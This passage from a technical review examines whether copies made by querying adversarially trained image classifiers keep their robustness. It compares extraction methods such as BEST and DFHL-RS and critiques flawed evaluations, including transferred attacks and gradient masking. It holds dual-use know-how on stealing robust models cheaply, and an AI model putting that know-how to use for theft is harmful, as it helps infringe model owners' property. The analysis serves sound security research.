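where each alteration $\delta_i$ stays fixed throughout training. This is ordinary training on a set twice the size. It teaches the network to classify one extra point in the ball around each image, and nothing in the formula penalises errors elsewhere in the ball. The alterations presumably came from the ordinary victim, and after retraining they no longer show where the new network is weak.

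If the test images also came from the ordinary victim, the hardened victims were facing the kind of alteration they had trained on. They would score very well even if they could not withstand an attack computed from their own parameters. Khaled and colleagues report that hardened victims did far better than ordinary ones, and take this as proof that the training worked.

Clean accuracy supports the same conclusion. The ordinary SVHN victim scored 96.14%, and all eight hardened victims scored slightly higher, 96.43% on average. The value of ε used in training made no visible difference, although 0.15 is nearly five times the usual limit for colour photographs. Mądry and colleagues lost almost eight points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit. SVHN is a different dataset, and a model can keep its clean accuracy and still be robust. But robustness at ε = 0.15 on colour photographs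 with no loss of clean accuracy would have been a far more remarkable finding than either of the paper's conclusions. A simpler explanation is that extra training data improved accuracy a little.

The ​printed PGD formula uses ε as the step size, which adds to the doubt, and the paper doesn't give the number of steps. If the code also took steps of ε, started from the original image and projected onto a ball of radius ε, each pixel could only keep its original value or change by exactly ε in either direction, apart from clipping at black and white. This version of PGD could not find an error that requires changing pixels by half of ε.

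The formula may be a misprint. But if the code follows it, the PGD examples were weak in both training and testing, so good scores under "PGD" would be poor evidence that either the victims or the copies are robust.

### What the box plots can hide

Khaled and colleagues report accuracy under attack only in box plots, with no numbers in the text or tables. Each box for hardened victims pools models trained at different values of ε, and a second box pools their copies, so two similar boxes do not show that each copy is as robust as its own victim. Suppose four victims score 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, and their copies score 60%, 50%, 40% and 30%, respectively. The boxes would be identical, even though two copies differ from their victims by 30 points.

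The box plots also cover perturbation sizes at which the comparison means very little. Khaled and colleagues tested up to ε = 0.3 but used at most 0.15 in training to avoid ruining the images. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, an effective attack at the upper end of the test range should reduce any model's accuracy to chance or below, so the victim and the copy would score equally because both had failed.

The comparison is also limited by having only one copy of each victim at the largest budget. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* examined a set of copies that matched the victim almost equally well and found that they could differ considerably in other respects, such as how fairly they treated different groups of people. It did not measure adversarial robustness, but the same reasoning applies. The victim's answers to a limited set of queries do not determine a unique copy, so a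 second training run could produce one that agrees with the victim about as often as the first but has different robustness.

Comparing each copy's accuracy under direct attack with its own victim's would test the second conclusion. Li and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that copies made with ordinary images can have good clean accuracy but do not keep the victim's robustness.

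## Does a copy trained on ordinary images stay robust when it is attacked directly?

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training, then copied it using ordinary images. They gave the copier half of the 10,000 test images and kept the other half for testing. The copy was also a ResNet-18, first trained without adversarial training on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small general photographs. The copier made 200 passes through its 5,000 images, each time sending the victim cropped, flipped, rotated and slightly noisy versions, and trained the copy on the answers. This took about a million queries.

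They then attacked each model directly at ε = 8/255. For each kind of label, the table shows the copy's results at the point in training where it did best under PGD-20 and at the end of training.

| Model | Clean | Agreement with victim | PGD-20 | CW, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 82.92% | 100% | 51.62% | 50.14% | 47.90% |
| Hard-label copy, best under PGD-20 | 58.74% | 64.02% | 5.26% | 5.60% | 3.70% |
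| Hard-label copy, end of training | 74.12% | 81.58% | 3.22% | 3.20% | 1.92% |
| Soft-label copy, best under PGD-20 | 76.14% | 82.78% | 1.82% | 1.08% | 0.46% |
| Soft-label copy, end of training | 75.84% | 82.22% | 1.80% | 1.06% | 0.36% |

The better soft-label copy agreed with its victim on more than four fifths of the test images, but under AutoAttack it classified only 23 of 5,000 images correctly. Copying with Knockoff Nets similarly gave high clean accuracy but almost no accuracy under PGD-20.

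The hard-label copy that scored 5.26% was only half trained at that point, so it is less of an exception than it looks. Choosing a copy by its accuracy under attack can even select a broken one. When Li and colleagues used soft labels to copy a hardened Wide ResNet (a ResNet with more channels per layer) into a VGG network, the "most robust" copy scored 10.00% on clean images and 10.00% under every attack. A network that gives every picture the same label would get these same scores, since no attack can lower its accuracy.

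The collapse occurs across several victims. Li and colleagues hardened two architectures, training one version of each with PGD and another with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises a network when its answer changes within the ball. They made soft-label copies of all four victims with ResNet-18 and with a Wide ResNet. Even at their best, the eight copies kept between 0.86% and 2.92% accuracy under PGD-20, and at most 0.50% under AutoAttack.

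Under a smaller attack, PGD-20 with an L2 limit of 0.5, copies of the main victim kept between 24% and 29% accuracy. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image, a change of that size moves each value by about 2.3/255. So the copies have some resistance to very small changes, but it disappears well before the changes reach 8/255.

### What the victim's answers leave open

A soft label over ten classes contains nine independent numbers, since the ten probabilities add up to 1. To a first approximation, how those numbers change near the image depends on their gradients, each of which has 3,072 entries. The label doesn't contain the more than 27,000 further numbers per image that the copier would need to match the victim's behaviour even very close to that image. The labels determine the copy's outputs at the queried images but not the decision boundary between them, so the copy can learn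 any features that fit those outputs, including ones that a tiny change to the image reverses.

Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, made this argument precise. Knowledge distillation is the owner's version of copying: a "student" network learns from the soft labels of a "teacher", usually on the teacher's own training images. Write $L_S$ and $L_T$ for the losses of student and teacher on a picture $x$. A slightly tightened form of their bound says that for any alteration $\delta$ within ε,

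$$|L_S(x+\delta) - L_T(x+\delta)| \le |L_S(x) - L_T(x)| + \epsilon \, \|\nabla_x L_S - \nabla_x L_T\|_1 + \gamma_S + \gamma_T.$$

The terms $\gamma_S$ and $\gamma_T$ measure how far each loss is from linear inside the ball. Ordinary distillation acts directly only on the first term on the right.

Their measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this. They distilled a TRADES-trained Wide ResNet into MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. The student trained by plain distillation had the lowest loss on clean images of all their students, but its gradients differed from the teacher's by an average of 1.96 (in L2), compared with 0.59 for a student also trained to match the teacher's gradients. Matching gradients raised accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 from 5.97% to 17.81% and slightly improved clean accuracy. The teacher's accuracy under the same attack was 56.68%, so gradients at the training images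 are only part of what the student lacks. A copier who sees only the victim's answers couldn't use this method as it stands, because it requires the victim's gradients.

### Students that inherited robustness

*Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) reported that some students taught only on clean images were robust, even though such images leave so much open. The students learned purely by imitating a teacher, with no true labels, and were attacked with PGD-20. Li and colleagues later called it impossible to get a robust model from clean data only. The first five rows of the table are for CIFAR-10 and the last is for CIFAR-100.

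| Teacher | Student | Clean, teacher | Clean, student | PGD-20, teacher | PGD-20, student | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | ResNet-18 | 94.75% | 94.92% | 0.0% | 0.0% | n/a |
| ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-18 | 76.54% | 76.13% | 44.46% | 40.13% | 90% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | MobileNetV2 | 76.54% | 76.86% | 44.46% | 38.21% | 86% |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES | MobileNetV2 | 84.92% | 85.6% | 56.61% | 21.69% | 38% |
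| Wide ResNet, PGD | MobileNetV2 | 84.41% | 92.49% | 45.75% | 5.46% | 12% |
| Wide ResNet, PGD | MobileNetV2 | 59.9% | 25.54% | 28.36% | 1.30% | 5% |

The results in the second and third rows would help a thief a great deal, since clean distillation of a MobileNetV2 took about 5 hours on one graphics card, while adversarial training of the same network took 41 hours.

Masked gradients are unlikely to explain the high scores. They are a concern because Goldblum and colleagues divided all logits by a temperature of 30 during training, which resembles defensive distillation, a method that saturates the loss. But students of the ordinary teacher were trained the same way and had no accuracy left under PGD-20, so the procedure alone doesn't defeat the attack. A MobileNetV2 student trained at a temperature of 1 also kept 35.44% accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues didn't try stronger attacks on the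 students taught with clean images, so the true figures are probably a few points lower. The gap to the copies that Li and colleagues made would still be very large.

So robustness can survive copying with clean images, at least from one teacher. Greater robustness doesn't explain that teacher's advantage over the others, since the PGD-trained ResNet-18 and the PGD-trained Wide ResNet were within 1.3 points of each other under attack, yet their MobileNetV2 students ended up 33 points apart.

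The student of the PGD-trained Wide ResNet was 8 points more accurate on clean images than its teacher, which is odd for a network trained only to imitate. The most likely explanation is that the teacher had nearly memorised its training images. Its outputs on those images would then be almost the same as the true labels, and training on them would produce something close to an ordinary network. The student's clean accuracy was 92.49%, very near the 91.82% of an ordinary MobileNetV2 in the experiments of Shao and colleagues. The ResNet-18 teacher was less accurate and presumably less confident, so its soft labels carried more information about how it classified each image.

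Goldblum and colleagues also mixed true labels into the training loss on purpose, using the ResNet-18 teacher and a MobileNetV2 student:

| Weight on true labels | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 38.21% | 76.86% |
| 1% | 28.36% | 82.93% |
| 5% | 9.65% | 91.58% |
| 10% | 7.96% | 92.34% |
| 50% | 2.73% | 92.14% |

Giving true labels 5% of the weight removed three quarters of the inherited robustness. It also raised clean accuracy by almost 15 points, so a thief who checked only clean accuracy would consider the change a large improvement.

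The weight given to true labels explains much of the disagreement between the two distillation studies. Both trained MobileNetV2 students from a TRADES-trained Wide ResNet with 84.92% clean accuracy, apparently the same released network. The student trained only on the teacher's answers had 21.69% accuracy under PGD-20. Shao and colleagues gave true labels half the weight, and their student had 5.97%. On ImageNet, with the same weighting, a ResNet-18 student of a robust ResNet-50 had 1.5% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.003, compared with 59.4% for its teacher and 2.0% for a ResNet-18 with ordinary training.

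Later work on adversarial distillation, in which the student trains on adversarial images with the teacher's soft labels, also suggests that the teacher's confidence matters. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, found that a teacher with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack produced a student with 44.07%, while a teacher with 56.94% produced one with 52.21%. The teachers that produced less robust students gave very confident answers on images altered to fool the student. When Lee and Chung mixed true labels into a good teacher's answers, the student's predictions under attack became less stable.

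A possible mechanism comes from Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. For each of several architectures, they trained 60 robust networks on CIFAR-10 and counted the training images that all 60 got wrong. There were 8,979 for MobileNetV2 and 1,559 for a large Wide ResNet. On images that only the larger network can learn robustly, a confident teacher trains the student towards predictions the student can't make robustly, and in their theoretical model the student fits them by memorising noise. The argument concerns students trained on adversarial images, so it applies to clean-image copying only by analogy. It would be consistent with ResNet-18 teachers giving better results than Wide ResNet teachers, but nobody seems to have separated the effects of the teacher's size and confidence in the clean-image case.

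### Which differences explain the conflict?

Khaled and colleagues reported that copies were as robust as their victims, but none of the direct-attack results above supports that. The most robust student kept 90% of its teacher's accuracy under PGD-20, and most kept far less. Their weaker claim, that copies of hardened victims resist attacks better than copies of ordinary ones, has good support. Using the same architectures for both pairs, Goldblum and colleagues measured 38.21% accuracy under direct attack for a student of a hardened teacher and 0.0% for a student of an ordinary one.

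The perturbation size affects how large the inheritance looks. These are the PGD-20 results of Shao and colleagues on CIFAR-10:

| ε | Robust teacher | Its student | Same network, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.36% | 42.74% | 7.43% |
| 2/255 | 79.35% | 24.63% | 1.11% |
| 4/255 | 72.28% | 12.55% | 0.00% |
| 8/255 | 56.68% | 5.97% | 0.00% |

Under attack, the student is about half as accurate as its teacher at ε = 1/255 and about a tenth as accurate at 8/255, so the copy looks partly robust in a test at a small ε and barely robust at 8/255. But the student trails by at least 39 percentage points throughout this range, so the choice of ε can't explain the equal robustness that Khaled and colleagues reported, unless ε was large enough to defeat both models.

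The source of the adversarial examples is a much better explanation. Khaled and colleagues probably used transferred examples, while the other three studies attacked each model directly. Another good explanation is that Khaled and colleagues trained their victim models on a fixed set of adversarial examples, which may never have made those models very robust. Either cause could produce the result alone, and the published figures don't show which did.

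Neither cause explains the other conflict. Li and colleagues and Goldblum and colleagues both trained a ResNet-18 to copy a PGD-trained ResNet-18, then attacked the copy with PGD-20. Under attack, the copy made by Li and colleagues was 1.82% accurate, and the one made by Goldblum and colleagues was 40.13% accurate.

Soft labels can't be enough to make a copy robust, because the copy that scored 1.82% was trained on them, and the hard-label copies did slightly better. The copy's architecture seems to matter little. Switching the student from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2 lowered robustness by two points in Goldblum and colleagues' study, and Wide ResNet copies did as badly as ResNet-18 copies in Li and colleagues' study. The training schedule doesn't explain the difference between the two studies' results either, because it was nearly the same in both, including the passes at which the learning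 rate dropped.

Memorised answers are a weak explanation here too, because Li and colleagues queried the victim with images that weren't in its training data.

The remaining differences are mostly in the query images and the starting point. Goldblum and colleagues had the full training set of 50,000 images, ten times as many, and more varied images seem to help. Their MobileNetV2 student's accuracy under PGD-20 was 38.21% with random crops and flips and 32.05% without them. (The caption to these results names a Wide ResNet teacher, but the 38.21% figure exactly matches the one for the ResNet-18 teacher.) Adding adversarial examples made on the teacher raised accuracy only to 38.33%, so extra queries near the same images don't always help.

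Li and colleagues also started their copies from parameters produced by ordinary training on Tiny-ImageNet, and Goldblum and colleagues don't describe doing this. Fragile features learned in that training could easily survive if nothing in the copying penalises them. The victims also differed, with clean accuracies of 82.92% and 76.54%. The number of images seems the most plausible cause of the two studies' different findings, but no published result isolates its effect.

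One experiment could separate all of these. It would use three ResNet-18 victims trained on CIFAR-10: an early and a late checkpoint from one run of PGD adversarial training, and a third model trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples. The copier would query each victim with four sets of images: 5,000 of the victim's training images, 5,000 images outside its training set, all 50,000 training images, and 50,000 ImageNet photographs. For each victim and query set, the copies would train on either hard or soft labels, starting from either random parameters or parameters pretrained on Tiny-ImageNet. Three runs of each of the 48 combinations would produce 144 copies.

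If every copy were a MobileNetV2 and received the same number of updates, training them would take about a month at the speed Goldblum and colleagues reported for a single graphics card. Each copy would then be tested at perturbation sizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, both on PGD examples made on its victim and with AutoAttack run on the copy itself.

If transferred examples caused the apparent equality, the same copy will score close to its victim on the first test and far below it on the second. If fixed adversarial examples made weak victims, the third victim will itself lose most of its accuracy under AutoAttack. If a shortage of images is the cause, copies made with 5,000 training images should be less robust than those made with 50,000. If memorisation is the cause, the late checkpoint should produce more fragile copies than the early one when the copier uses the victim's training images,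 and the difference should be much smaller when the copier uses images the victim was not trained on.

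## How much robustness do the most robust copies keep, and does the answer depend on the attack?

A copy trained by querying the victim with ordinary pictures is usually accurate but vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Two extraction methods aim to copy the victim's robustness as well, by querying it with pictures on which the copy is undecided. They are Boundary Entropy Searching Thief (BEST), which Li and colleagues presented at ICLR 2023, and DFHL-RS, from *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (AAAI 2024). In their main CIFAR-10 tests, the BEST copy kept 61% of its victim's accuracy under AutoAttack, and the DFHL-RS copy kept 82%.

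A brief search found no results of this kind from January 2025 onwards. More recent work on copying from hard labels seems to have other aims. For example, *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation Towards Data-Free Model Stealing* (Pei et al., 2025) tries to reduce the number of queries and judges copies by how consistently they match the victim. The figures below therefore show what copiers could do in 2023 and 2024.

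### Why query near the border?

A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if no border between classes passes through the ball around it. The victim's label for a picture far from any border gives the copier almost no information about whether a border passes through that ball.

In the earlier one-pixel example, the victim's border between dark and light is at 0.5 and the copy's is at 0.35. Repeating the copier's queries at 0.2 and 0.8 would change nothing, because the copy already matches the victim there. A query at 0.35, on the copy's border, is more useful. The victim labels it dark, and training on that label moves the copy's border up to, say, 0.42. An attacker with ε = 0.2 can raise the dark pixel only to 0.4 and lower the light one only to 0.6, so the copy now resists every permitted change, as the victim does, even though its border is still in the wrong place.

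Real pictures have thousands of pixel values, so a border that has moved out of the ball in one direction may still cross it in another. The copier therefore has to keep searching for undecided points around each picture as the copy changes, using the copy's gradients.

### Uncertain examples

Write $q_k(x)$ for the probability that the copy gives to class $k$. Li and colleagues call $x$ a δ-uncertain example if

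$$\max_k q_k(x) - \min_k q_k(x) \le \delta.$$

Every picture satisfies this with δ = 1, and δ = 0 requires all the classes to be equally probable. BEST looks for a picture $x'$ with a small δ in the ball around each picture $x$, gets the victim's label $y'$ for it, and trains the copy on the pair:

$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta, x', y'), \qquad x' = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left[\max_k q_k(x') - \min_k q_k(x')\right].$$

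The search for an uncertain example stops where the copy has no preference between classes. Adversarial training also has an inner search, but it looks for the point where the loss is highest, which can be well beyond the border, where the copy is confident of a wrong class. Li and colleagues argue that training on such pictures lowers the copy's clean accuracy and encourages it to overfit.

BEST alters a picture at random, as in the tests with ordinary pictures, and then takes ten steps of 2/255 inside a ball of radius 8/255. Each step brings the copy's output closer to the uniform distribution, which gives every class probability $1/K$, by reducing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. The copier sends the resulting picture to the victim and needs only a hard label in return. The total is again a million queries.

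The procedure is PGD with a different loss, so it takes about as much computation as PGD. For a ResNet-18, one pass of BEST through 5,000 images took 19 seconds including the queries, against 17 seconds for a pass of adversarial training on the same number. Copying one ResNet-18 into another therefore saves little computation per pass. The saving is larger when the victim is a bigger network than the copy.

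Li and colleagues ran BEST on a victim with ordinary training to test whether the queries alone could make a copy robust, whatever the victim's answers. The copy was accurate but as fragile under PGD-20 as its victim, so the robustness of the other copies must depend on the answers of a robust victim.

The source of the pictures matters a great deal too. These are the copies' accuracies under AutoAttack for one hardened ResNet-18 victim:

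| Pictures that BEST started from | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 house numbers (SVHN) | 40.36% | 15.10% |
| 5,000 from CIFAR-100 | 59.82% | 19.96% |
| 5,000 from STL-10, a set similar to CIFAR-10 | 63.48% | 22.26% |
| 5,000 from CIFAR-10 | 71.24% | 29.20% |
| 5,000 from CIFAR-10 and 5,000 from STL-10 | 74.46% | 33.50% |

Even pictures of house numbers, which are unrelated to the victim's task, gave a far more robust copy than ordinary CIFAR-10 queries did. The largest set raised the share of robustness kept from 61% to 70%. All these copies started from pretrained parameters. Without pretraining, the 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures gave only 20.72%, so pretraining helps when the queries are uncertain examples, though its effect may differ for copies made with ordinary pictures.

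### High-entropy examples

DFHL-RS replaces the uniform target with the entropy of the copy's output,

$$H(q) = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k,$$

which is higher when the copy is less sure. Its queries, called high-entropy examples, come from repeated steps that raise the entropy:

$$x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x H(q(x^t))).$$

*Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* presents this as a different objective from BEST's, but the two are the same as printed. With $u$ for the uniform distribution, the paper's version of the BEST loss is

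$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, u) = \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{1/K} = \log K - H(q),$$

so lowering it is exactly the same as raising the entropy. Yet the paper shows the two methods behaving differently on a toy problem with four classes. Uncertain examples gathered where all four classes meet, while high-entropy examples spread out along the borders.

The likeliest explanation is that the code used the reverse divergence,

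$$\mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, q) = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log q_k.$$

The standard function in the deep-learning library PyTorch computes this version if the programmer passes the model's output first. The two versions can move a picture in opposite directions. Suppose the copy gives a picture a 70% chance of being a cat, a 29% chance of being a dog, and a 1% chance of being in one of eight other classes. Lowering the reverse divergence favours a lower dog score, because 29% is already more than an equal share of 10%. Raising the entropy favours a higher one, which brings the picture closer to the border between cats and dogs.

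An attacker limited to perturbations of 8/255 needs to reach only one border between two classes, so the location of the point where all ten classes meet hardly matters. The definition of an uncertain example only partly accounts for this. A picture exactly on the border between cats and dogs, with 50% for each, has δ = 0.5, so it counts as only moderately uncertain.

The high-entropy method also sets no separate limit on the total change to a pixel. It takes ten steps of 0.03, so a pixel can change by up to 0.3, nearly ten times as much as in BEST. Removing the limit affected accuracy under PGD more than changing the objective did. In a test with a MobileNetV2 copy and CIFAR-100 pictures as queries, high-entropy examples gave the copy 50.12% clean accuracy and 18.98% accuracy under PGD. Going back to the BEST objective lowered these to 48.26% and 18.26%. Keeping the entropy objective but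 restoring a limit on the change gave 48.86% and 15.90%.

The same series of tests shows what the copier trades away. With a ResNet-18 copy, the options compare as follows:

| How the copier used the pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's labels, then adversarial training | 34.22% | 22.58% |
| Adversarial examples, labelled by the victim | 34.76% | 20.32% |
| Uncertain examples | 43.98% | 15.78% |
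| High-entropy examples | 49.38% | 19.60% |

Plain adversarial training gave the most robust copy here, but also the least accurate one. Using high-entropy examples lowered robustness by three points and raised clean accuracy by fifteen.

The full DFHL-RS method needs no real pictures. In each of 300 rounds, a second network generates 256 pictures, adjusting them until the current copy assigns them to randomly chosen classes, with a penalty if the classes are uneven. The copier adds them to the pictures stored from earlier rounds, then trains the copy for 500 steps on high-entropy examples made from the stored pictures, with hard labels from the victim. In total, the method makes 38.4 million queries based on 76,800 synthetic pictures. Halving the query budget lowered the copy's accuracy under AutoAttack by three to five points, depending on what the copier cut.

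### The gap, attack by attack

These are the main CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255. Every model is a ResNet-18, both victims were adversarially trained with PGD, and each model was attacked directly. "Kept" is the copy's accuracy divided by the victim's, and the gaps are in percentage points. Li and colleagues did not report FGSM results for BEST.

| Attack | DFHL-RS victim | DFHL-RS copy | Gap | Kept | BEST victim | BEST copy | Gap | Kept |
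|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 82.57% | 77.86% | 4.71 | 94% | 82.92% | 71.24% | 11.68 | 86% |
| FGSM | 56.99% | 44.94% | 12.05 | 79% | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| PGD-20 | 51.31% | 40.07% | 11.24 | 78% | 51.62% | 29.88% | 21.74 | 58% |
| PGD-100 | 50.92% | 39.87% | 11.05 | 78% | 51.42% | 29.68% | 21.74 | 58% |
| CW-100 | 49.68% | 40.64% | 9.04 | 82% | 50.14% | 30.56% | 19.58 | 61% |
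| AutoAttack | 47.91% | 39.51% | 8.40 | 82% | 47.90% | 29.20% | 18.70 | 61% |

The victims are almost equally robust, so the ten-point difference between the two copies under AutoAttack comes from the extraction. But DFHL-RS used about 38 times as many queries, so we can't tell from this difference which kind of query is better.

The gap between victim and copy is smaller under stronger attacks. For DFHL-RS it falls from 12.05 points under FGSM to 8.40 under AutoAttack, and the share of the victim's robustness that the copy keeps rises from 79% to 82%. This is mostly because weaker attacks overestimate the victim's robustness. Moving from PGD-100 to AutoAttack lowers the victim's robust accuracy by 3.01 points and the copy's by only 0.36. Masked gradients probably don't account for most of the copy's measured robustness, because AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients and the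 copy's accuracy still barely dropped.

CW-100 is stronger than PGD-100 against both victims but weaker against both copies. The differences are only about a point each way, but they are not due to chance. Li and colleagues tested BEST on 16 CIFAR-10 victim-copy pairs and found this reversal in every pair.

One plausible reason is that the victims trained on adversarial examples that raise the cross-entropy loss. They should therefore be especially robust to PGD on that loss, leaving more errors that CW finds and PGD misses. The BEST and DFHL-RS copies never trained on such examples. Three other copies in the same experiments fit this explanation only partly. They trained on PGD-style examples with hard labels and shared the victim's pattern when they were most robust, but had lost it by the end of training.

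The measured DFHL-RS gap is 11 points under PGD-100 and 9 points under CW-100.

### Do more robust victims give more robust copies?

The 82% is also the best result among six victims. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* reports ResNet-18 copies of victims with two architectures, each architecture hardened separately with PGD, TRADES, and STAT-AWP, a more recent form of adversarial training.

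| Victim | Victim, AutoAttack | Copy, AutoAttack | Gap | Kept | Gap under PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD | 47.91% | 39.51% | 8.40 | 82% | 11.05 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 48.09% | 37.09% | 11.00 | 77% | 13.94 |
| ResNet-18, STAT-AWP | 52.19% | 37.73% | 14.46 | 72% | 18.43 |
| Wide ResNet, PGD | 52.14% | 36.55% | 15.59 | 70% | 17.73 |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES | 52.21% | 33.94% | 18.27 | 65% | 20.20 |
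| Wide ResNet, STAT-AWP | 56.63% | 38.13% | 18.50 | 67% | 21.88 |

The gap between victim and copy is two to four points smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD-100 for all six victims. The share of robustness kept is less consistent across victims. The least robust victim produced the most robust copy, and the most robust victim's extra nine points did not make its copy more robust. The BEST results are similar. Its ResNet-18 copies of four victims had between 25.72% and 29.20% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the copy of the least robust victim again did best.

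A larger copy is slightly more robust. Copying the first victim in the table into a Wide ResNet instead of a ResNet-18 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 39.51% to 40.33%, the highest in the paper. A MobileNetV2 copy reached only 33.19%.

### Is BEST the most robust copy in its own tests?

Li and colleagues compared BEST with three forms of adversarial distillation, which they adapted for a copier who can only query the victim: Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD) and two later variants, IAD and RSLAD. In the main comparison, where victim and copy are both ResNet-18s, the hard-label versions score 29.98% to 30.10% under PGD-20, slightly above BEST's 29.88%, but 27.94% to 28.18% under AutoAttack, below BEST's 29.20%.

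Li and colleagues wrote that their other configurations gave the same conclusion, but their appendix doesn't support this for robustness. In 15 of the 16 CIFAR-10 pairs, all except the main comparison, at least one of the three other methods produced a copy with higher accuracy under AutoAttack than BEST did. Several of these leads are under a point and could be chance, and taking the highest of three results somewhat favours the other methods. But with MobileNetV2 copies, the lead is between 4.3 and 5.7 points for all four victims.

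A thief also wants accuracy, and those MobileNetV2 copies were 10 to 14 points less accurate than BEST's on clean pictures. BEST's copies also keep their robustness better as training continues, and BEST had the most robust copy at the end of training in 12 of the 16 pairs. So BEST balances accuracy and robustness well, but it doesn't reliably give the most robust copy.

A simpler approach is to make an accurate copy first and then train it adversarially. Li and colleagues did this with copies made from ordinary pictures and got 63.54% clean accuracy and 30.38% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 71.24% and 29.88% for BEST. They did not run AutoAttack on these copies. In their other tests, PGD-20 tended to overstate the robustness of adversarially trained models, so the half-point difference doesn't show which is more robust.

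### A ranking that PGD reverses

Measured robustness differs most between attacks for copies made with an older extraction method called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation (JBDA). JBDA moves each picture slightly along the sign of the copy's gradient, much as FGSM does, queries the victim for a label, trains the copy and repeats.

The table shows hard-label copies into a VGG network, an older design than ResNet, from each of four victims.

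| Victim | Method | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD | JBDA | 57.80% | 32.06% | 31.74% | 19.22% | 17.36% |
| | BEST | 66.84% | 27.54% | 27.46% | 27.88% | 26.76% |
| Wide ResNet, PGD | JBDA | 59.98% | 33.38% | 32.76% | 18.42% | 16.74% |
| | BEST | 67.84% | 27.92% | 27.66% | 28.16% | 26.90% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | JBDA | 51.74% | 33.46% | 33.18% | 19.06% | 18.16% |
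| | BEST | 65.26% | 28.54% | 28.42% | 29.24% | 27.72% |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES | JBDA | 53.78% | 31.40% | 31.14% | 21.14% | 19.68% |
| | BEST | 65.76% | 28.88% | 28.54% | 29.20% | 27.88% |

Under PGD-20, the JBDA copy leads by 2.5 to 5.5 points for every victim, but under AutoAttack it trails by 8 to 10 points. Someone who ran only PGD would pick the wrong copy for all four victims, even with 100 steps instead of 20.

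This looks like gradient masking. For the first victim, increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowers the JBDA copy's accuracy by only 0.32 points, so PGD has converged. Switching to the CW loss with the same number of steps lowers it by another 12.5 points. CW also uses the network's gradients, so they must be of some use, and the problem must lie in how the cross-entropy loss combines them, as it does when the loss is saturated. Dividing the copy's logits by a constant and running PGD again would test this directly. Li and colleagues don't discuss the reversal.

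Comparing architectures supports the same reading. JBDA's ResNet-18 copy of the first victim had 16.48% accuracy under PGD-20 and 15.42% under AutoAttack. Its VGG copy scored almost twice as high under PGD-20 but only two points higher under AutoAttack. If the VGG copy were almost twice as robust, the gap under AutoAttack should have been larger.

Something about combining VGG with hard labels seems to matter, though the published figures don't show what. The ResNet-18, Wide ResNet and MobileNetV2 copies made with JBDA don't have the problem, and neither do the VGG copies trained on soft labels, at least not to this extent. JBDA is similar to FGSM, and training on FGSM examples is known to produce masked gradients, but that similarity alone wouldn't explain these differences. Li and colleagues probably made the problem worse by taking each copy at the point in training where it did best under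 PGD-20, which favours any moment when PGD happens to fail.

### When CW is the weak attack

CW exposed the false robustness in the VGG copies, but it can also be the attack that fails. Li and colleagues tested some of their ResNet-18 copies of the ResNet-18 victim with an L2 limit of 0.5:

| Copy | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, soft labels | 76.14% | 25.10% | 23.60% | 61.22% |
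| ARD, hard labels | 57.82% | 42.56% | 42.50% | 53.92% |
| BEST | 71.24% | 49.68% | 49.52% | 65.98% |

The BEST copy scores 24.6 points higher than the copy made with ordinary pictures under PGD-20, but only 4.8 points higher under CW. The PGD figures are more reliable because PGD caused errors within the perturbation limit that CW missed. CW overstates the ordinary copy's robustness by at least 37.6 points, the difference between its CW and PGD-100 scores, and the BEST copy's by at least 16.5. Because the overstatement is larger for the ordinary copy, CW hides most of the BEST copy's advantage.

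CW even reverses one of the rankings. The ordinary copy is seven points ahead of the ARD copy under CW but 17 points behind it under PGD-20. The table does not give the number of CW steps, so it is hard to say why the attack was so weak. The fairly small limit of 0.5 can't be the reason, since PGD was effective within it.

Counting an image as correct only if the copy classifies it correctly under both PGD and CW would have avoided both mistakes. The published totals don't allow this, so the best available substitute is each copy's lowest score. In the first VGG comparison, that is 17.36% for the JBDA copy and 26.76% for BEST. In the L2 test, it is 23.60% for the ordinary copy and 49.52% for BEST.

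### Figures that look wrong

*Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* also reran BEST against its own CIFAR-10 victim. The copy's accuracy was 27.27% under PGD-100 and 28.33% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack starts with an improved version of PGD-100, so it should hardly ever leave accuracy a full point higher. The lower figure, 27.27%, is the upper bound to use for the copy's robust accuracy.

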